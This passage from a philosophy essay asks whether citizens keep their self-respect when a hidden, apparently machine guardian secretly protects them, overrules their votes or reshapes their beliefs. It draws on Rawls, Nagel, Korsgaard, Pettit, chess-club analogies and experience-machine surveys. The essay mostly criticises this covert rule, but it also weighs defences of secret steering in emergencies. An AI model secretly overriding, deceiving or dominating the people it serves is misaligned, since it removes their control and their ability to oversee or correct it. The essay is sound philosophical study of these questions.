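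The self-respect of the employers under the shaping guardian is in doubt because they may not know themselves well enough. Cholbi (2023), in *Respect, Self-respect, and Self-knowledge*, argues that self-respecting people try to understand their own values and character, and that the self-respect Rawls describes seems to require knowing one's conception of the good. The employers know what they now value, though they are wrong about why. But Cholbi's duty is to seek self-knowledge, not always to find it, so an employer who honestly asks himself why he changed fulfills that duty even if he wrongly concludes that he has matured.

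The guardian does worse by Cholbi's standard. Cholbi thinks respecting other people usually means treating them according to what they choose to show us, without using what else we know about them to manage their lives. The guardian used what it knew about the employers to bypass their judgment. It has a better excuse than a meddling friend, because the employers' distrust was harming other people, but it still didn't treat the employers as people who could answer for their own opinions.

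On a third reading, self-respect is a standing among other people. Rawls writes that in a just society, equal citizenship meets people's need for status, and that the basis of self-respect is the "publicly affirmed distribution of fundamental rights and liberties". Penny distinguishes being a free and equal citizen from feeling like one. The steered citizens feel like free and equal citizens and have equal rights, but they lack the final authority they think comes with those rights.

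However, self-respect can't be defined as standing. A man living in slavery may know that he is anyone's equal, and so respect himself, even though his society denies him the standing of an equal. In *Real Self-Respect and Its Social Bases* (2019), Christian Schemmel argues that much of the value of self-respect comes from its ability to survive such adversity, and that many theories of justice make it depend too heavily on continuous recognition by others. Even what he calls "standing self-respect" is an attitude toward one's own status. If Schemmel is right, the minority might have kept its self-respect after losing the vote, and the guardian can claim less credit for preserving it.

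It makes more sense to treat standing as a social base of self-respect, and probably the most important one. Justice then requires that people have equal standing, which normally leads them to respect themselves. This fits Rawls's decision to distribute the social bases of self-respect and not self-respect itself. The steered society can therefore be unjust even if every citizen fully respects themselves, because justice requires that citizens share final authority over the gravest questions, and they only believe that they do.

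## Loss of self-respect that nobody notices

The steered citizens wrongly think they have final authority, so they will never miss it. The principle that philosophers call the experience requirement holds that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects her experience. If that is true, citizens who never learn of the guardian are no worse off for their mistake, in self-respect or in anything else.

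### The chess player

Irene joined a chess club after her husband died. Last year she played 40 games and won 30. She would have won only 12 if the other members had tried to beat her, but they felt sorry for her and agreed to let her win more often. They are strong enough players to lose convincingly, and nobody will ever tell her the truth. Irene now teaches beginners on Saturdays and tells her sister that she is one of the best players in town.

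The chess player is still confident, probably more than she has ever been, but her confidence rests on the false belief that she won all those games by playing well. Her opponents also don't treat her as an equal, because at chess that would mean trying to beat her.

We can change the story to match each guardian. In the backstop version, everyone plays to win, and one member secretly pays the overdue rent to keep the club open. Irene wins her 12 games and knows roughly how good she is. In the steering version, her opponents throw the few games that decide the club championship and play honestly the rest of the year. She earns most of her wins, but not the ones she is proudest of. In the shaping version, someone trains her in her sleep until she can win 30 games against people who are doing their best. She really is that good, but she credits the books she reads at breakfast.

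| | Is their confidence intact? | Is its ground true? | Does anyone fail to treat them as equals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | Yes | Mostly false | Her opponents |
| Citizens under a backstop guardian | Yes | True about governing themselves, false about how safe they have been | Perhaps the guardian, by keeping its secret |
| Citizens under a steering guardian | Yes | False about their most important elections | The guardian, when it overrules them |
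| Citizens under a shaping guardian | Yes | True about how they now act, false about why | The guardian, when it changes their minds without giving reasons |

Since confidence stays intact in every row, the experience requirement would clear all three guardians of harming anyone's self-respect by deceiving them.

### Can an unfelt loss be a loss?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people who accept the experience requirement allow that an event outside the mind, like winning a Nobel Prize, can make someone's life go better, but only through its effects on her mental states, such as pleasure. By that measure, the thrown games did Irene a lot of good.

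Thomas Nagel attacked this view in his essay *Death* (1970). He imagined a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back, and despise him while being polite to his face. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a misfortune even though he never finds out. Discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, Nagel argues, not the other way around. Irene's case seems to support him. If someone told her about the games, she would be angry with the players. If the discovery were the only harm, it would make more sense for her to be angry with the person who told her.

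A defender of the requirement can answer that betrayal usually causes pain eventually, so people learn to hate betrayal itself and still hate it in the rare case where it causes none. This may well explain Irene's anger, but it doesn't show that her anger is mistaken.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a more extreme case. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine makes you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, you enter for life and forget that you entered. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have taken this refusal as evidence that we want more from life than good experiences.

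Irene's life is very different from life in the experience machine. Her club and her friendships are real, and only 18 results are fake. The lives of citizens in the guarded society differ from it even more. So even if the machine refutes the experience requirement, it doesn't show that the citizens have lost much. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, whom the Internet Encyclopedia also discusses, is more like Irene. He dearly values the love of his family and the respect of his colleagues, but they are all pretending for their own gain. Irene's friends deceive her out of kindness, so we may feel less indignant about her case.

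Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, which are the things she has a stake in. This definition does not mention experience. Feinberg also distinguishes the fulfillment of a want, which requires that the thing she wants happens, from the satisfaction she feels when she believes it has. Irene wanted to become a strong player, and she is satisfied because she believes she has become one, but her want is unfulfilled.

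Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, develop a similar idea. They take a person's welfare to be the fulfillment of her desires, so a bad state of affairs has the form "Mary desires that *p*, and *p* is not the case". They also think most people have an intrinsic desire not to hold false beliefs, even if they seldom think about it. A false belief can therefore be part of a harm as well as a cause of it. Irene's desire to win by her own play is frustrated, and so is her desire not to be wrong about whether she did.

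Someone who wants to keep the experience requirement could add that the harm occurs only if Mary also *believes* that *p* is not the case. Fehige and Wessels reject this because something other than the desire itself would then count. They compare it to a promise to a dying novelist to publish her book. If only her belief mattered, the promise would have done her all the good it could once she died believing it.

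On their theory, a steering guardian's overall effect on people depends on how strong the desires it fulfills and frustrates are. Members of the minority presumably want to keep the vote and to owe it to their fellow citizens, but they surely care much more about keeping it. The guardian fulfills the stronger desire and frustrates the weaker one, so it leaves them better off on balance, though it harms them in one respect. Someone who never cared who protected the minority loses even less.

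*The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* still defends the experience requirement. It argues that a theory of well-being should explain both what well-being is and which beings can have it, and that the two answers should fit together. A stone can't be well or badly off, plausibly because it feels nothing. If a creature has well-being only because it can feel, it would be surprising if things it never feels could change how much it has. But this inference isn't secure, because a capacity can be necessary for having something without being involved in every change to it. For example, only a being that can care about things can have a favorite tree, but the tree can burn down while she is asleep.

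*Happiness and Ignorance* (2018), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes the more modest claim that the familiar example of a happy wife with an unfaithful husband is unconvincing, because happiness that rests on a false belief is still genuine if the person sincerely feels it. That seems right about happiness, and Irene really is happy. But she also believes that she is good at chess, and her sincerity can't make that belief true.

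### What the experiments found

If almost everyone refused the experience machine, the best explanation might be that contact with reality is good for us in itself. Over the past two decades, philosophers have used surveys to test whether people do refuse it, and why.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed Nozick's question. Undergraduates with no background in philosophy imagined learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, then said whether they wanted to leave the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions with 24 participants each. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent chose reality, compared with 50 percent of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 54 percent of those told nothing about their real life.

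De Brigard concluded that people mainly prefer the life they are used to, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also considers aversion to risk. The samples were so small that one student more or less changes a result by about four percentage points, and De Brigard didn't ask the same students Nozick's original question.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who answered a version of Nozick's question, 66 (84 percent) chose reality. Other students read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. They were asked what would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Neither option was clearly the status quo for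 Boris, and the students had no personal stake in the choice. Only about 45 percent of them chose reality.

However, Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people can think reality is good for us and still think that so much pleasure is worth more. Rowland therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 73 chose the real life.

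The Internet Encyclopedia considers this result badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland did ask them to explain their choice, and found that only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. Another difficulty is the freebie problem. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that only experience matters. If both lives are equally happy, you should still choose the real one, because you lose nothing by doing so and you might be wrong that only experience matters. So nine people in ten could choose reality without caring about it very much.

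Other experiments suggest that people's reasons are mixed. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71 percent refused a machine but only 47 percent refused a pill. The pill makes people feel better without giving them a false picture of the world, so some people may object to the illusion more than to the artificial happiness. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans online whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine, and 58 percent said no. Another 101 people answered the same question after reading that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and only 32 percent said no. People may value reality largely for the particular people in it, and all three guardians leave citizens with real families and friends.

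The closest experiment to Nagel's case doesn't involve a machine. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) studied how people judge lives in which good feelings and good circumstances don't go together. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues) describes two of these studies, in which participants rated the life of a cheerful, satisfied man before and after learning that, unknown to him, his family and friends despised him. Their ratings depended mostly on his state of mind, whether they were asked if he was happy, was doing well or had a good life. What he didn't know affected ratings of whether he was "doing well" more than ratings of whether he was "happy", but still much less than how he felt did.

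Bronsteen and colleagues then ran their own studies, including one about a painter named Richard. Versions of his story differed in how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how successful he became. Participants rated how well his life went for him on a scale from 1 to 7. All three factors affected the ratings, and happiness was especially important.

These surveys make it hard to claim that everyone shares Nozick's intuition, because people's answers shift with small changes in the story. Philosophical training may not help much either. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly in some way, for example by worrying about a girlfriend left outside, compared with 39 percent of other people.

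But a survey can't show what is good for people, since most people could be wrong. Their answers may also be inconsistent. Weijers notes that people confidently say whether, in general, an event they never experience can make their life worse, and then often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their back.

The experiments also concern happiness and well-being, but we want to know about self-respect. A better experiment would describe Irene and a twin who won all her games honestly. It would ask whose life is going better, let people answer "neither", and then ask separately whether Irene has less self-respect and whether her opponents have wronged her. I expect many people to say that Irene is doing fine and that her opponents shouldn't have done it.

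### Four complaints on Irene's behalf

Someone who thinks Irene has lost self-respect might mean any of these:

1. The deception has damaged her attitude toward herself.
2. Her attitude is undamaged but unwarranted.
3. Her attitude would not survive the truth.
4. Her opponents disrespect her, whether or not they harm her.

Damage to the attitude would be a loss of self-respect on anyone's account, but Irene hasn't suffered any. Neither have the guarded citizens.

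The complaint that Irene's attitude is unwarranted is partly right. If self-respect includes confidence in one's abilities, as Rawls thought, and that confidence has to be warranted, then some of her self-respect is defective. But the thrown games mostly gave her false confidence rather than taking away true confidence. Without them, she would have known that she could win about 12 games in 40, and she still can. However, she can no longer tell which wins she earned. Only 12 of her 30 wins were genuine, so if she took credit for one at random, she would probably be wrong.

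The same is true of the steered citizens. If the guardian had done nothing, the minority would have lost the vote, and nobody could have taken pride in protecting it. The guardian gave citizens undeserved pride and made their real successes harder to recognize.

Irene's belief that she matters as much as anyone else does not depend on how well she plays chess, so it is true however many games were thrown. Citizens are likewise right to think of themselves as one another's equals, whatever the guardian does. The unwarranted part of their self-respect therefore concerns their achievements and how much power they have, not their basic worth.

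Irene's confidence might collapse if she learned the truth. That shows what her confidence depends on, but a vase isn't broken just because it would break if dropped. She might also take the news better than her friends expect. She could be furious for a month, ask for honest games, lose most of them, and keep teaching the beginners. Citizens might be just as resilient, especially after learning of a backstop guardian. However they would react, a possible future collapse is not a present loss of self-respect.

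People can also wrong someone without harming her. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but he had no right to be there. If Irene's opponents wrong her in a similar way, she has lost some of their respect, but not her self-respect. Other people's respect normally helps support self-respect, so this is still a loss in its social bases, whether or not she ever feels it.

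Citizens who never learn of a steering guardian therefore lose some self-respect, but only if self-respect must be warranted, and only the part that rests on their supposed achievements and authority. Under a backstop guardian, the unwarranted part shrinks to their pride in having kept themselves safe, and under a shaping guardian, it is their pride in having become better people by themselves.

### Kind deceptions

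When Irene's opponent leaves a queen where Irene can take it, she deceives Irene but doesn't lie, because she hasn't said anything. She lies when she says afterward, "I didn't see that coming." Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, draws the same distinction with a husband who fears that his wife may kill herself. He could tell her that there are no sleeping pills in the house, or he could hide them. A hidden guardian mostly hides things rather than lying, but the usual objections to kind lies still apply to it if they concern what deception does to the person deceived.

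In *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, Hill (2012) sets aside lies that hurt people, break promises or may come to light, and asks why the remaining lies still seem objectionable. The thought experiment sets aside much the same things. Hill doesn't think it's enough to say that we always have some obligation to tell the truth, because we would still want to know why.

One possible answer is that deception interferes with people's choices, though Stokke doubts that this covers every case. When the police tell a widow that her husband died instantly, though he died in great pain, they may not affect any of her decisions. But they distort her picture of her own life, and Stokke suggests that this may reduce her control over it in a broader sense. Steering affects choices more directly. If members of the minority had known how many people wanted to take away their vote, some might have campaigned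 harder, talked to hostile neighbors, or moved abroad.

Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* compares two explanations of why we shouldn't lie to people for their own good. The first is that people usually know best what is good for them. This gives the guardian an easy excuse to lie, because it usually knows better than they do. Korsgaard prefers to consider the Kantian explanation that a person has the right to decide about her life because it is *her* life, even if she decides badly.

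She illustrates it with someone who borrows $50 by falsely promising to repay it next week. The lie wrongs the lender even if he would gladly have given the money away, because he never got to decide whether to give it. Similarly, if I steal your voter registration card and vote for the candidate you would have chosen, you still have a complaint. The steering guardian has a weaker excuse than the thief, since it brings about a result that many voters would not have chosen.

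On this view, we may lie to people for their own good only when we could also use force on them for their own good, as with someone who is out of his mind. Korsgaard allows encouraging lies to children, because children need confidence to become independent adults. A father may let his six-year-old daughter win at chess, and he will try harder as she improves. Irene's friends treat her as the father treats his daughter, but they have no plan to stop.

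Korsgaard deliberately leaves out lies that protect third parties, so a defender of steering can argue that the guardian's lies are of this kind. The guardian deceives the minority's opponents to protect the minority, not to improve the opponents' lives. The police may use force against a mob that is about to burn the minority's ballots, so perhaps deception is also permissible when nothing else would protect the minority's rights. I think this is the strongest argument for steering in an emergency. But it doesn't justify deceiving the minority, who threaten nobody and have an obvious interest in knowing how many people threaten them.

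*Respectful Lying* (Strudler, 2016) argues against Korsgaard that some lies respect a competent adult's autonomy. For example, if your friends are planning a surprise party for you, telling you the truth would spoil something you want. Strudler thinks a lie can be respectful when the truth would undermine a person's choices and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think she has most reason to choose.

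Irene's friends might pass this test if she had come to the club only for company and hated losing. But she wants to be good at chess, and nobody can give her that by playing badly. For the same reason, a steering guardian can't use deception to give citizens the self-government they want.

A backstop guardian has a better case for secrecy. Suppose citizens want both to survive and to govern themselves, but would leave every hard decision to the guardian if they knew about it. Keeping it secret would then protect both of the things they want. But the citizens never find out, so unlike someone deceived about a surprise party, they can't say afterward whether they minded. The guardian has to be right about what they want without asking them.

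### Does a backstop guardian insult anyone?

A nurse in Irene's club has noticed that Irene's lips sometimes turn blue, so she keeps a defibrillator behind the bar and sits near Irene on match nights, but she never helps Irene with a move.

The nurse who is ready to restart Irene's heart doesn't insult her chess or her judgment, because nobody can restart their own heart. A backstop guardian likewise responds to a real limit on what citizens can do, not to a disagreement with them. Korsgaard warns against treating people's disagreement with us as evidence that they can't make their own decisions. A steering guardian is much more at risk of this mistake, because it acts precisely when it thinks citizens are choosing badly.

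But the nurse ought to tell Irene about her lips. Irene could then see a doctor, take medicine, and perhaps never need the defibrillator. By saying nothing, the nurse decides for her how much she should know about her own heart. The guardian does the same when it spoils the samples and leaves the laboratory's owners thinking their seals are sound. Any insult here lies in the assumption that citizens couldn't cope with the truth.

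The guardian could avoid much of this without revealing itself. It could make the faulty seal fail during a safety test, so that the inspectors find it and the legislature learns how close the country came to disaster. Citizens would still be wrong about who had helped them, but they would know about the danger and could respond to it. A guardian that respected them would hide as little as it could. Sometimes even a warning would expose the guardian or teach someone how to release a virus. It would then have a reason for silence that doesn't depend on a low opinion of anyone.

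### Power that nobody sees

Suppose the club's owner can expel any member for any reason. He likes Irene and would never expel her. Philip Pettit would say that the owner still dominates her, because she can play there only as long as he lets her. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit makes the same point about a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order.

People in this position often flatter those above them, watch their moods and keep quiet. Pettit therefore proposes an "eyeball test", on which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The guarded citizens pass it easily, partly because they don't know there is anyone to fear. Since the power over them is hidden, they don't develop the servile habits that make ordinary domination so degrading. For Pettit, though, those habits are effects of domination, and people can be dominated without them.

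Rost reports Pettit's view that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. Rost looks for such control in the European Commission. Citizens don't elect the Commission directly, but courts, a parliament and member states can check it. Some critics still think citizens have too little say over the Commission, whereas they have none over a hidden guardian. Rost also suggests that several superintelligent systems with different aims might restrain one another. Hidden guardians could do this too, which would make abuse less likely, but citizens would still have no control over them.

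Pettit's view also counts against a backstop guardian, because domination depends on what the guardian *could* do. An agent that can destroy a virus in any freezer can probably also tamper with any news feed. A device that could only destroy deadly viruses would dominate citizens far less than an all-powerful guardian that chooses to do only that, even if the two acted identically for a thousand years.

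Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), doubts that domination is the right complaint. Someone almost always has the power to interfere with us, if only because enough of our neighbors could band together against us. If unchecked power is objectionable in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could escape it. Defenders of Pettit can reply that neighbors who haven't organized aren't yet an agent with power over anyone. Kolodny thinks people really object to inferiority, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy, so that the slave's complaint is that another human being is set above him.

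If this explanation is right, it matters what the guardian is. A secret committee of twelve citizens plainly ranks itself above everyone else, even if it means well. Irene's friends do something similar when they decide that she needs their pity more than a real game. It is less clear that people can be socially inferior to a machine. Nobody feels demeaned because an earthquake could kill them, and a device that only destroys viruses seems more like a fortunate feature of the environment than a superior. But a machine that judges citizens' votes and overrules the bad ones does what a ruler does, and it would be strange if the citizens had no complaint simply because it isn't human.

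On either view, a citizen can understand her worth without understanding her position, as when a woman knows she is her husband's equal but doesn't know that the law lets him take her wages. Her self-respect is sound, and she is still entitled to a better law. The guarded citizens could improve their position slightly by passing a law on secret rescues, which they could later repeal. A benevolent guardian would presumably obey the repeal, though Pettit would point out that it would do so only because it wanted to.
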